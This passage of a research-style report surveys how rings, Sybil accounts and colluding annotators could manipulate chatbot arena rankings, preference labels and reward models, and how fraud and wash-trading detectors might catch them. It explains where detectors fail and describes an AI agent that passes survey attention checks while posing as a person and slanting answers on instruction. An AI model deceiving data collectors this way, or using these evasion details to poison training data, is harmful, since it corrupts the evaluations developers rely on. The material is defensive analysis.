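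The researchers planted artificial rings in two sets of bids. One came from a real AI conference with 596 reviewers and 526 papers. The other was partly synthetic, with 2,483 reviewers and 2,446 papers. They varied the size of the ring and the share of possible bids that its members made on each other's papers, then ran several detectors, including FRAUDAR.

FRAUDAR worked very well on the real conference data when at least 20 people made 80% or more of the possible bids. It failed completely with 14 people, even when they bid on all of each other's papers. When a ring of 10 did this, the best detector's output had an average overlap of only 31% with the true members. For comparison, if a detector flagged ten people and half of them were innocent, the overlap would be 33%, because only 5 of the 15 people who were flagged or in the ring would be in both groups.

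In the real conference data, rings that escaped detection got a member assigned to review up to 30% of their papers, and up to 54% of members had at least one paper reviewed by another member. Detection is difficult partly because honest reviewers with the same speciality also bid on each other's papers. The partly synthetic data contained many groups of four honest reviewers who had made every possible bid on each other's work, so no detector could tell a ring of four from these groups by bids alone.

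These conditions resemble paid annotation in some ways. A few dozen annotators at one vendor may collude under their real names, without a large supply of fake accounts, and honest colleagues with the same training will often agree. The study may underestimate how well detection would work for annotation, because its detectors saw only bids and authorship. A labelling company also knows when each person worked and how long each task took, and SynchroTrap and CopyCatch both depend on timing.

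In another respect, AI developers have a harder problem. Members of a ring have to exchange favours, so their bids link them to each other. Annotators paid by the same outsider have no favours to exchange, and the outsider may not appear in the data at all.

### When the platform chooses the comparison

Arenas and many labelling platforms also lack most of the evidence that these methods rely on. Amazon reviewers choose which products to review, so two accounts with the same unusual list of products have made the same choices. An arena draws models at random for its visitors, so any overlap in the models two accounts have judged is mostly due to chance.

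Suppose an arena has 129 models, as in Huang and colleagues' simulation, and picks them with equal probability. An account will be shown about 102 of them in 100 chats. Two unrelated accounts with 100 chats each will have about 80 models in common, so almost every pair of active accounts would appear to share targets. Comparing exact pairs of models doesn't help much either, because there are 8,256 possible pairs and two such accounts will have only about one in common, whether or not the same operator controls them.

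An arena could instead link an account to a model only when the account votes for it, since the visitor does choose the winner. But an operator usually wants to promote one model, and CopyCatch and Mukherjee's method both need several shared targets. FRAUDAR also gives an attack that promotes only one model a low score. If 50 accounts promote five products with 100 reviews each, the block scores about 0.98, but if they promote only one, it scores 0.21. A leading model with tens of thousands of honest votes would lower the score to about 0.1. Random assignment makes the attack even harder to detect, because it keeps sending honest voters to the promoted model.

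A platform therefore needs to build the network from things that visitors do choose. In a text arena, the prompt is probably the best candidate. An operator who relies on certain prompts to recognise the target model's answers will tend to reuse them, and may reuse the same underlying question even if a chatbot rewords it. The platform could group prompts by meaning and treat each group as a target. Beutel and colleagues note that CopyCatch can compare links by wording or network address as well as by time. The platform would need to give common questions less weight, as FRAUDAR does with popular products, because thousands of honest visitors ask for a poem or test the same riddle. An arena that supplies the prompts itself would not have this evidence.

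The same idea may work better for user ratings, because an operator who wants to teach a chatbot a false claim has to keep bringing it up. The claim can be the shared target, even if each account submits only two ratings. A false claim about current news would be harder to spot than one about an invented animal, because honest users would be discussing the same events.

Timing can connect accounts too, but only if they are active enough. Suppose 100,000 honest accounts are each active in two randomly chosen hours of a week. There are 14,028 possible pairs of hours, so about seven accounts would share each pair by chance. With five active hours each, there would be about a billion possible combinations, and only about five pairs of accounts would match exactly. Real people's hours match more often than this, because they sleep at night and rush to try new models. SynchroTrap would also have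 missed a group of fifty accounts, however well their hours matched, because Facebook discarded clusters of fewer than 200.

Once prompts or timing have connected some accounts, the platform can pool their votes and test them for bias, as in the previous section. Because models are assigned at random, it can also test whether the group votes mainly when one model appears. An honest visitor doesn't know which models are answering, so their behaviour should depend on the answers and not on the models' identities. An operator who votes only when the target appears will leave almost all other chats without voting. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, the operator voted in fewer than 2% of chats, and always when the same model appeared. A single account may cast too few votes to show this pattern, but it would be obvious in the group's combined record.

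The platform could make the same comparison for other session habits, such as how long visitors read before voting and whether they ask a follow-up question. An unusually good or bad answer may also affect these habits, so a fair comparison would need other models of similar quality. The operator can respond by voting in chats without the target, which Min and colleagues showed can even help the attack, and by spending as long on those chats as an ordinary visitor would. This takes more work and gives the platform more records of the accounts' activity.

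### Likes and downloads of models and datasets

The original methods transfer most directly to places where people choose their targets freely. On Hugging Face, users can like models and datasets, much like starring repositories on GitHub, and a developer might choose a training dataset partly because it is popular. A seller who uses the same accounts to promote many datasets would create the kind of block CopyCatch looks for. Someone who creates fifty accounts to like a single dataset wouldn't create such a block, but might still be detectable through the other warning sign seen on GitHub, accounts that star one project and then become inactive.

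Download counts are harder to check because people can download many models without an account, which leaves the network with no user accounts to link to those models. Sudden popularity is also weak evidence of fraud. According to *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models*, an individual's compressed version of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini had 304,000 downloads in May 2025, almost as many as the original's 316,000. A detector that treated high download counts for unknown uploaders as suspicious would flag many ordinary, useful models.

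## Market surveillance methods for tracing common ownership

Brokers must know who their customers are, so stock market regulators can often look up which accounts share an owner, whereas review sites have to infer it. Regulators need this information because a trader with several accounts can make an asset look more actively traded than it is.

In *wash trading*, a trader buys from themselves or an accomplice without really changing what they own. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives and prediction markets, defines it as apparent purchases and sales made "without incurring market risk or changing the trader's market position" (quoted in Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*). In a similar practice, *matched orders*, people agree in advance to enter buy and sell orders of about the same size and price at about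 the same time. US law prohibits both.

### One customer number across all brokers

For decades, US regulators traced traders by sending brokers questionnaires called blue sheets. An electronic version followed in the late 1980s. Combining such data from many markets was slow and prone to error, according to the *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US stock markets. The SEC therefore ordered the exchanges in 2012 to design a single database of stock and options orders, the Consolidated Audit Trail. The exchanges reported that it was fully running in July 2024.

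The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) explains how the database links a customer's accounts at different brokers. Suppose Ann has accounts at two brokers. Each broker runs her Social Security number through the same scrambling formula and sends only the result to an isolated part of the database. The two results match, so the database gives both accounts the same customer ID, which the brokers never see. Regulators can then follow all of Ann's orders under one ID, and would notice if one of her accounts kept selling to the other.

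The ID also covers people other than the account's owner. The rules define a customer to include anyone whose trading instructions the broker may accept for the account, so the ID of a trader with formal authority over three relatives' accounts should appear on all three. If the relatives place the trades themselves on the trader's informal instructions, the database won't record the connection.

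The database now holds much less personal information than its designers planned. In 2020 the SEC let brokers stop reporting Social Security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it stopped requiring names, addresses and years of birth for most US individuals. In January 2026 it extended this change to foreign customers and companies, and required the deletion of the details already stored. The customer IDs remain, so a regulator who finds a suspicious pattern can ask the broker for the customer's name.

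Critics doubt that this makes the data anonymous. The Financial Information Forum, an industry group, pointed out that there are only a billion possible Social Security numbers, so anyone who obtained the scrambled values could scramble every possible number and look for matches. The exchanges replied that they keep the values in a separate database that very few staff can open. They can't delete the values, because the database would then give Ann a new ID every time a broker reported her. Another trade group, SIFMA, objected that once a regulator knows who is behind an ID, it can follow that person's trades indefinitely. The SEC kept the IDs because linking orders to one customer across markets was a main reason for building the database.

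On 20 November 2026, the SEC also proposed taking over the database, according to Randall's *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (2026). Exchanges and brokers would still report substantially the same information, but Congress would pay for the system. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) adds that 29 exchanges and associations would give up control, and that the public can comment until 25 January 2027. The proposal would also require firms to keep most clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time and to save the synchronisation logs for at least three years, because investigators can't reconstruct a sequence of orders if the clocks don't match.

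### Looking for people who trade among themselves

Traders in cryptocurrency markets often have no verified identities, so researchers look for signs of common ownership in the trades. The idea that colluding traders deal mainly with one another goes back at least to work by Girish Palshikar and Manoj Apte in 2008.

One approach looks for closed loops. If A sells 100 tokens to B, B sells them to C, and C sells them back to A, three trades have taken place but everyone owns what they owned before. Victor and Weintraud's *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges* (2021) first finds groups of accounts that repeatedly trade in circles, then searches their trades for sets that leave each account's holdings nearly unchanged. The method allows small differences because traders pay fees and may vary the amounts to avoid notice. But it can miss a loop that fails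 to close because a stranger bought the tokens that C meant for A.

Sirolly and colleagues designed a method that does not need closed loops. They applied it to Polymarket, a prediction market where people buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Polymarket did not verify identities, so one person could trade from any number of blockchain accounts, called *wallets*.

The method gives each wallet an initial score between 0 and 1, which is the share of its trading volume in markets where it closed a position. Closing means getting rid of at least 99.5% of the shares it had built up. Honest traders also close positions, so the researchers then adjust each score to take account of the wallet's trading partners:

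new score = ½ × (initial score + average score of trading partners)

The average gives more weight to partners the wallet trades with more. The researchers repeated this step until the scores stopped changing, which took 12 rounds.

Suppose wallets A and B close all their positions and do 95% of their trading with each other and the rest with outsiders whose scores average 0.4. Both wallets start with a score of 1 and settle at 0.97. An honest day trader who also closes every position but trades only with people whose scores average 0.4 starts at 1 and ends at 0.70.

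The method flags a trade only if both wallets score above a threshold. For each market, it sets the threshold between 0.8 and 0.99, at the value where the suspected wallets trade least with other wallets. If more than 10% of their trading still involves other wallets, it flags nothing in that market.

Sirolly and colleagues analysed 67.7 million trades, worth $15.5 billion, from November 2022 to October 2025. The method flagged 24% of all shares traded. The weekly percentage peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% the following spring and was back at about 20% in early October 2025. A single fixed threshold for every market would have flagged 18% of shares at 0.99 and 29% at 0.9.

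The researchers had no confirmed list of wash traders to check these results against, but they could see direct payments between wallets. In one case, payments connected 1,028 wallets that had traded $407 million and lost only $511 in total. The method flagged 99.9% of the trading within this group, but none of the trading in another group of 1,816 wallets. The second group's central wallet kept at least 3,000 shares while it traded, so its holdings did not repeatedly return to zero, which is the pattern the method detects.

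Other estimates of wash trading differ widely. Fortune (2024) reported an estimate by Chaos Labs, a crypto research firm, that about a third of the trading on Polymarket's 2024 presidential market was wash trading. Sirolly and colleagues' method flagged nothing in the main Trump and Harris markets, because no threshold separated suspected wash traders well enough from other traders. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) counted only trades between a wallet and itself, or between two wallets that quickly reversed roles, and reported a median of 0.97% across 600 markets as a lower bound. That median describes a typical market, so it isn't directly comparable to the 24%, which is a share of all trading. Sirolly and colleagues found suspicious trades in fewer than 10% of markets, and they stress that their own figures are also estimates (Fortune, 2025).

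Combining trades with other links between wallets seems to help trace common ownership. *Beyond the Surface* (2023) did this for NFTs (tradable digital collectibles) and detected many previously unflagged cases.

### Testing the sizes of trades

Many cryptocurrency exchanges don't publish which account made each trade, so graph methods can't be used on their data. *Crypto Wash Trading* (Cong, Li and colleagues, 2021) tests trade sizes instead, using 448 million trades from 29 exchanges. Three of the exchanges held a New York licence, which has strict rules on compliance and customer identity.

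Their first test uses Benford's law, which describes the first digits of many naturally occurring numbers:

P(first digit is N) = log₁₀(1 + 1/N)

Under Benford's law, about 30.1% of numbers start with 1 and 4.6% start with 9. The law tends to hold for quantities that grow by multiplication, as a trader's budget does when they reinvest their profits. On one licensed exchange, 32.75% of Bitcoin trade sizes began with 1. All three licensed exchanges passed the test for this pattern, but half of the 16 less prominent unlicensed ones failed it for at least one currency.

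The second test relies on the fact that people tend to choose round numbers. A person might buy 0.5 or 1 Bitcoin, while a program that generates fake trades is more likely to produce amounts such as 0.4837. The third test checks whether very large trades are as common as they are in ordinary financial markets.

Cong and colleagues also used round numbers to estimate how much trading was fake. Suppose licensed exchanges have two unrounded trades for every round one. If another exchange reports 100 round trades and 900 unrounded ones, that ratio accounts for only 200 of the unrounded trades, so the method would count the other 700, or 70% of all trades, as fake. Their estimate for the unlicensed exchanges averaged 77.5% of volume.

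The roundness estimate depends heavily on the benchmark. Honest trading programs also produce unrounded amounts, and an unlicensed exchange may have more of these programs. Three large exchanges, including Binance, passed the Benford test for every currency, yet the roundness estimate attributed an average of more than half of their volume to wash trading. The tests also can't show which trades were fake or who made them.

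Exchanges had a reason to fake volume because websites ranked them by volume and customers used the rankings to choose an exchange. Arena operators should recognize this incentive. Cong and colleagues estimated that an exchange with 70% fake volume gained 46 places. After they circulated their findings, several websites stopped ranking by volume alone.

### What votes and labels lack

A wash trade needs a buyer and a seller, so an operator who controls both leaves a record that connects the two accounts. A vote or preference label involves only one account, so fifty accounts can promote the same model without creating any transactions between them to trace.

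Part of Sirolly and colleagues' method could still be useful, because it works on any network where each account has a suspicion score. A platform could connect accounts that share unusual prompts, score each for biased voting, and average the scores across neighbours. This would be a variation on searching for dense blocks, with the same weakness if the accounts shared nothing. Trading loops have a closer equivalent where contributors check each other's work. If a labelling company lets staff choose whose labels they approve, it can look for small groups that mostly approve one another.

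Tests on trade sizes transfer poorly to votes and ratings, because a vote has no size and Benford's law doesn't apply to ratings from 1 to 5. An arena could compare other quantities, such as how long people read before voting, against a baseline from voters whose identities it has checked. But Cong and colleagues were looking for fraud that made up most of an exchange's volume. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, 3,127 votes, or 0.18% of the total, took the fifth-ranked model to first place. An error of one percentage point in the baseline would hide an attack five times as large.

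Market surveillance is more useful for its identifiers, record-keeping rules and focus on who profits. A 2025 dispute shows how much an AI platform might gain from them.

### The Reddit user who bet on a ranking

In 2025 an anonymous Reddit user claimed to have manipulated the Chatbot Arena ranking and made money by betting on it. Commenters mentioned profits of $10,000 and $15,000. The arena replied that it had protections, that an attacker might not notice when it filtered out their votes, and that it would release a test showing that such an attack fails. The post was then removed, and one commenter said the arena had requested this. Critics noticed that the arena had described its defences in general but had not said that it blocked these votes, although the post contained enough detail to look for them.

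Both sides could have been sincere. When a platform discards votes silently, as TTS Arena does, the attacker can't tell whether their votes counted. If the ranking then happens to move in the intended direction, the attacker will believe the attack worked.

| Point in dispute | Record that would settle it | Who would have it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the user cast the votes | Times, accounts and network addresses of the votes | Arena |
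| Whether the votes counted | Which votes the filter discarded, and when | Arena |
| Whether they changed the ranking | The ranking on the day, recomputed without them | Arena |
| Whether the same person profited | Purchases, payouts and proof of who controls the betting account | Betting exchange and the user |

The arena could probably have settled the first three points by itself if it had kept its logs. The date it discarded the votes matters because a bet pays out based on the ranking at a set time. If the arena removed the votes a week after that time, it protected the ranking but not the people on the other side of the bet.

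The fourth point would have been harder to establish. On an exchange like Polymarket, anyone can see what a wallet bought and what it was paid, but not who owns it. The user could have proved ownership by signing a message with the wallet's secret key. Without the user's cooperation, investigators would have had to match an anonymous wallet to arena visitors who may not have logged in, using little more than timing and perhaps a network address.

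Betting records would be more useful if both companies knew who their customers were. As calculated earlier, an arena that tests 100,000 accounts needs to see 24 straight votes for an average model before it can safely flag an account. If only 200 of those accounts belong to people who bet on that model, the arena can test just those and flag an account after 15 straight votes. A shared customer ID would help even more. If a bettor had spread 150 votes over 50 accounts, the ID would put all 150 into one record, where the bias would be obvious.

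People who follow AI closely may both bet on models and vote in the arena, so an overlap between bettors and voters does not prove manipulation. A bettor may also sincerely prefer the model they backed. The arena could test this by comparing an account's votes from before and after the bet, since a sincere preference should appear in both. This only works for accounts with enough earlier votes, and an operator can avoid the check by opening new accounts.

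### Betting as a motive

When no one can bet on a model ranking, the obvious suspects for manipulating it are developers and their investors. A betting market also gives people with no ties to a developer a reason to manipulate the ranking, and they can profit from a model's fall as easily as from its rise.

Suppose shares that pay $1 if model B leads on 31 May cost $0.20. A bettor who buys 12,500 of them spends $2,500 and makes a $10,000 profit if B leads. By the earlier estimate, moving the fifth-ranked model to first place would cost about $976 on an arena that allows 100 chats per account and requires US phone numbers. A bettor can choose an easier target, such as two models that are almost tied, and needs the change to last only until the market pays out. The main limit on the profit is how many shares other people will sell at a low price, so a bettor has little reason to attack the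 arena when the market has little money in it.

An exchange's rules affect how easily investigators can trace the money. Sirolly and colleagues reported in January 2026 that Polymarket charged no trading fees and formally excluded US residents, who could evade the ban by disguising their location. Its rival Kalshi verifies customers' identities. An arena whose rankings people bet on could at least monitor the prices. A sudden large purchase of shares in an unlikely winner might indicate planned manipulation, although the buyer could also be someone who knows that a strong model is about to be released.

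### Who could keep the records

The volume of data would not be an obstacle. The arena dataset in Huang and colleagues' study contained 1.7 million votes in total, while the Consolidated Audit Trail's designers planned for 58 billion records a day. The audit trail's 2025 budget was over $248 million, more than four times the SEC's original estimate.

A bigger problem is finding an identifier that an operator can't buy in bulk. The audit trail works because an honest customer has one Social Security number and brokers check it. Phone numbers are too cheap to serve the same purpose, and identity checks are unrealistic for casual voters.

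Paid annotation is a better fit because labelling companies have to pay their workers, and many presumably collect tax or bank details to do so. If several companies supply the same AI developer, an independent body could receive a scrambled version of these details and tell the developer that accounts at three suppliers belong to one person, without revealing the person's name. To prevent the attack that worried the Financial Information Forum, the body could have the details scrambled with a secret key, so that an outsider who obtained the results couldn't reproduce them by trying every possible number. This method would not expose a worker who rents an account from someone else, and a match would not prove wrongdoing, because many people legitimately work for several companies.

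For bets on rankings, the natural holder of the records in the United States would be the CFTC or an organisation it supervises. The CFTC already regulates prediction markets, but an arena isn't an exchange. Investigators can generally demand records in a particular case, but routinely matching voters with bettors would probably need a new rule requiring arenas to keep and report voting logs, just as brokers are required to report to the audit trail. In the EU, companies would also need a legal basis for sharing the data, since scrambled identifiers can still count as personal data. Any such law would have to say how long the records may be kept and forbid other uses, such as employers checking who rates chatbots or how somebody bets.

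A narrower arrangement would avoid a permanent database. The SEC is urging the exchanges to build a system that lets regulators request personal details only for the customers they are investigating. An arena could similarly keep its own logs. If it found a suspicious group of voters just before a market paid out, it could ask an independent body whether any of them had a large bet on the result. The body would need access to the betting exchange's customer records, but the arena would learn nothing about anyone else's bets.

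## Collusion among paid annotators and survey respondents

Labelling companies know more about their annotators than arenas know about their voters, but they designed most of their checks to catch people who rush or guess. Those checks may miss an annotator who works carefully but takes money from an outsider to favour one brand.

Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, describe the usual checks. A platform can give the same task to several workers and combine their answers, hide gold questions among the tasks, or study how people behave while they work. It can also test whether a worker's choices are consistent, since someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. *A Misreport- and Collusion-Proof Crowdsourcing Mechanism without Quality Verification* (2020) observes that such schemes assess tasks or workers one at a time.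 A group that agrees on its answers beforehand can win the majority vote while every member still looks consistent.

### When the colluders look most reliable

A majority vote gives a careful worker and a careless one the same influence. The *Dawid-Skene model*, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, instead estimates how reliable each worker is, without knowing any of the right answers. For tasks with two possible answers, a simple version works like this:

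1. Take the majority's answer to each task as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate each worker's accuracy, a, as the share of tasks on which they gave the guessed answer.
3. Guess the answers again, giving each worker's vote a weight of ln(a / (1 − a)).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

A worker with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.2, one with 60% gets 0.4, and one with 50% gets 0. Below 50% the weight is negative, so the model treats that worker's vote as evidence for the other answer. The full model uses probabilities instead of firm guesses, and separately estimates how often each worker mistakes one answer for another. *Blackbox Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* notes that models of this kind easily detect workers who answer at random or contradict everybody else.

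Colluders can make the model rate them as more accurate than honest workers. Suppose five workers answer the same 100 yes-or-no tasks, and each is right 90% of the time when answering honestly. Three of them agree to give the wrong answer to 20 tasks and answer the other 80 honestly. Their true accuracy is 72%, compared with 90% for the two honest workers.

On the 20 chosen tasks, the three colluders outvote the other two, so the first guess is wrong every time. Against these guesses, each colluder appears 92% accurate and each honest worker 74%. The next round gives the colluders more weight, which makes their wrong answers look even more certain. The estimates settle at 92.3% for each colluder and 72.8% for each honest worker. A colluder's vote then counts about two and a half times as much as an honest worker's, and a company that pays bonuses for estimated accuracy would reward the colluders.

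### Errors that agree too often

The model goes wrong because it assumes that workers make their mistakes independently. That assumption can be tested on pairs of workers. If two workers have accuracies a and b and err independently, they should give the same answer with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

A pair that agrees much more often than this may be copying or following a plan. The test is only as good as the accuracies that go into it, though, as the same five workers show:

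| Pair | Actual agreement | Expected from Dawid-Skene's estimates | Expected from true accuracies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two colluders | 86% | 86% | 60% |
| Two honest workers | 82% | 60% | 82% |
| One colluder, one honest worker | 68% | 69% | 68% |

The test flags the two honest workers as colluders when it uses Dawid-Skene's estimates. The model estimates that both workers have low accuracy, and they agree more often than those estimates predict. Agreement alone shows that the workers have split into two camps, but identifying the honest camp requires outside evidence.

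With the true accuracies, the colluders agree 26 percentage points more often than independent workers would, a gap of about five standard deviations. A gap this large would rarely occur by chance, even among the 499,500 pairs that a company with 1,000 workers has to test. If experts have also determined the correct answers, the company can compare the workers' errors directly. Two independent workers with 72% accuracy would both be wrong on about 8 of the 100 tasks, while the two colluders are both wrong on about 21.

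The company has to measure those accuracies on tasks that include the subject the colluders care about. If it checks only ordinary tasks, the colluders will score 90%, their expected agreement will be 82%, and their actual agreement of 86% will look unremarkable. Honest workers also make the same errors when questions are confusing or instructions are unclear, so a company should compare a suspicious pair with other people who did the same tasks.

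### Groups that recognise gold questions

Gold questions could supply this outside evidence. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, so a worker who provides 400 labels would answer 20. Experts usually have to write the gold questions, and the company pays workers for answers it already knows. Companies therefore keep the set small and show the same questions to many workers.

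Checco and colleagues showed that a group can exploit this. Suppose a job has 1,000 ordinary tasks, each needing three answers, and 20 gold questions. A hundred workers each do 30 ordinary tasks and 5 gold questions, so each ordinary task appears three times and each gold question 25 times. If 20 of the workers compare what they saw, they will have seen each gold question about five times between them, but most ordinary tasks once or not at all.

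The researchers built a system that makes this comparison automatically and tested it with data from a real crowdsourcing platform. The system still identified gold questions that were generated by a program, because the variants resembled one another. It needs some data first, so it can't identify a gold question the first few times one appears.

In their experiment, workers spent more time on the flagged questions but did not neglect the others, and the overall quality of their work rose. Checco and colleagues see the system partly as a way for badly paid workers to gain some power over the companies that monitor them. A group that wanted to steer a model could use the same knowledge to answer the gold questions honestly and bias its answers to other questions, and its members would still have excellent scores.

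A company can keep workers from recognising checks by choosing which pieces of ordinary work to check after the work is done. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* mentions this alternative, in which experts validate selected answers. But experts can only validate an answer if the question has a right one.

### Scoring people who judge by taste

Preference labels often have no right answer. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among four answers to everyday requests, and found wide variation in values within every country. Some grieving people might want a chatbot to mention faith, while others might not. An annotator can choose either kind of answer without making an error that the company could count.

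Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, worked out what this does to expert checks. They assume that an annotator judges a certain share of comparisons carefully, η, and guesses on the rest. The annotator then agrees with an expert with probability

(1 + cη) / 2

where c measures how strongly annotators and the expert lean the same way. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first answer in every comparison, and the expert also has a 70% chance of choosing it. Then c is 0.16. A perfectly careful annotator agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and one who flips a coin agrees 50% of the time, so it takes a lot of checking to tell them apart.

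Liu and colleagues examined four real datasets. On three of them, even an ideal expert who knew exactly what share of people preferred each answer had to check 100 to 500 labels per annotator to tell careful annotators from careless ones. An annotator may produce 1,000 labels a week. Liu and colleagues point out that a company that can afford to have experts check several hundred of these could hire the experts to do the labelling.

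They propose showing annotators some comparisons twice. A careful annotator should usually make the same choice again, whatever their taste. If careful annotators change their minds 5% of the time, they will repeat 95% of their choices, while one who chooses at random will repeat 50%. This 45-point gap is much wider than the 8-point gap in the expert check, and it does not depend on how much people disagree with one another.

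Liu and colleagues designed the test to catch tired or unskilled people and say they do not assume bad intentions. The test compares each annotator only with themselves, and someone who always chooses the answer that praises a certain brand is perfectly consistent. Fifty colluders doing this would all get good scores.

Cai and Li developed a method for ordinary users, whom a company can't ask to repeat comparisons. The company generates one answer with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model more often, so the method estimates each user's attentiveness from

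chance of choosing the stronger model = ½ + η × (μ − ½)

where μ is the share of comparisons in which people in general prefer the stronger model. The company has to know μ or make reasonable assumptions about it. If a user chooses the stronger model 60% of the time, they could be fully attentive when μ is 60%, or barely attentive when it is 100%. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few tens of examples to find out.

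Suppose μ is 70% and one of an operator's accounts rates 100 comparisons. In 90 of them it votes as an attentive user would. In the other 10 it promotes a false claim, which comes from the stronger model half the time. The account will choose the stronger model about 68 times, so the method will estimate its attentiveness at 0.9 and probably keep all its ratings, including the 10 planted ones. The method also assumes that each user acts independently, so it would treat fifty such accounts as fifty attentive people.

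The test for pairs doesn't require known correct answers and can be adapted to preferences. If 70% of people prefer one answer, two unrelated annotators will agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Two colluders who coordinate their answers on a fifth of their comparisons will agree about 66% of the time. That is less than two standard deviations above the expected 58% over 100 shared comparisons, but more than five over 1,000.

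Few pairs of annotators share that many comparisons, though. The dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues released has 233,319 comparisons, and at least ten people judged the same answers in over 2,582 cases. This much overlap is unusual. A company could assign the same comparisons on sensitive subjects to several annotators, but two people with the same religion may agree more often than strangers without colluding.

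### Comparing each annotator's effect on the model

Another approach compares how each annotator's judgments change the model, so it works even when annotators judge different answers. It comes from *federated learning*, in which many phones or computers train a shared model on their own data. Each participant sends a server a list of proposed changes to the model, called an update, but keeps its data private, so the server can't inspect the data for signs of tampering.

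Clement Fung, Chris Yoon and Ivan Beschastnikh designed FoolsGold for this setting in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018). They reasoned that Sybil participants with a common goal will send similar updates, while honest participants have different data and will send more varied ones. FoolsGold adds up each participant's updates over time and compares the totals, u and v, with the cosine similarity:

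similarity = (u · v) / (length of u × length of v)

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results. Updates of (3, 4) and (6, 8) push the model in the same direction and have a similarity of 1, while updates of (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. FoolsGold reduces the weight of participants whose updates closely resemble someone else's, with an adjustment that protects honest participants who resemble a Sybil by accident. It doesn't require the number of Sybils in advance, but it can't catch a lone attacker because no other participant sends similar updates.

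A developer could compute a similar update for each annotator by adding up how each of their labels would change the reward model. Applying FoolsGold directly to these updates would probably flag most of the workforce. Honest annotators follow the same guidelines and prefer many of the same things, such as correct answers, so their updates would resemble each other.

The developer can remove much of this common part by measuring the updates after training. Labels the reward model already predicts then barely change it, while surprising labels change it most, just as upsets change ratings most in an arena. The remaining updates mostly reflect each annotator's disagreement with the others, and colluders should disagree in the same direction.

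A simplified calculation suggests how sensitive this could be. Suppose each annotator provides 400 labels on close comparisons, and honest labels push in random directions in 1,000 dimensions. Two unrelated annotators will typically have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero. If two colluders each plant 40 labels pushing the same way, their similarity will be about 0.82. With 8 planted labels each, it will be about 0.14, which a few unrelated pairs among 1,000 honest annotators would reach by chance.

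Real labels would be harder to separate, because honest disagreements also follow patterns. For example, annotators who dislike long answers would form a visible group. If colluders provided most of the labels on a narrow subject, the reward model would learn their bias, and their labels would no longer look surprising. To catch them, the developer would have to train a reward model without the suspected group's labels and compare those labels with its predictions.

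### Westwood's AI survey respondent

An operator might not have to recruit anyone if software can pass for a paid respondent. The best-known test of this comes from political science. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that can complete an online survey by itself.

The agent has two parts. One reads the survey page and enters the answers, imitating a person's reading speed, mouse movements and typing errors. The other is a language model, in most tests OpenAI's o4-mini, which decides what to answer. Westwood gave the model an invented identity for each survey, with an age, income, education and home state, and let it remember its earlier answers. Westwood also used a general prompt of about 500 words to instruct it to answer as that person would.

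Westwood tested the agent 300 times on each of 20 attention checks from published research. It made 10 mistakes in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. It never claimed to have done something impossible, such as visiting the moon. Researchers also try to expose AI with tasks that few people can do, such as reciting the US Constitution, but the agent declined these 97.7% of the time.

Westwood's AI respondent could also follow instructions to slant its answers. Without such instructions, it named China as America's main military rival 86% of the time. When Westwood added one sentence telling it never to give answers that were negative towards China, this fell to 12%. Partisan instructions changed its views on candidates but left its stated party affiliation about the same, so checking the sample's political balance would not have revealed the manipulation. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52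 such respondents could have reversed the leader in each of seven national polls taken before the 2024 US election. The polls had about 1,600 participants on average.

Each survey cost Westwood's agent about $0.05 to complete, and a typical survey pays $1.50. For most of the tests, Westwood had the language model answer the questions directly, without the slower part that imitates a person using a web page. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that Westwood never tested whether an agent could join a managed panel, build up a credible history there and stay undetected. Such panels check devices and track behaviour over many surveys. One of the critics works for Prolific, a company that runs such a panel, and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their letter, but the difference between completing a survey and staying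 undetected over many surveys is important for annotation, where a person works for the same company for weeks or months.

### How many respondents are AI agents

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026; a different Zhang) measured the problem on seven platforms. The researchers first gave 12 tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents, and kept the five that separated the two groups well. The best test analysed typing, and others used instructions in transparent text that only software would read. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of the five.

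On Prolific, 6% of respondents failed, not significantly more than in person. The rate was 41% in a sample from Amazon Mechanical Turk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. Some of those who failed may have been people who pasted in text or looked up answers. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study that found likely AI text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but in about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth.

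Open surveys have less protection. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that its organisers advertised on social media in September 2025, expecting about 60 responses. They received 32 in three weeks, and the total jumped to 2,334 in the fourth. The organisers suspected that AI had written most of these. The burst was easy to spot, but an operator who wanted to shift the results quietly would have sent far fewer responses.

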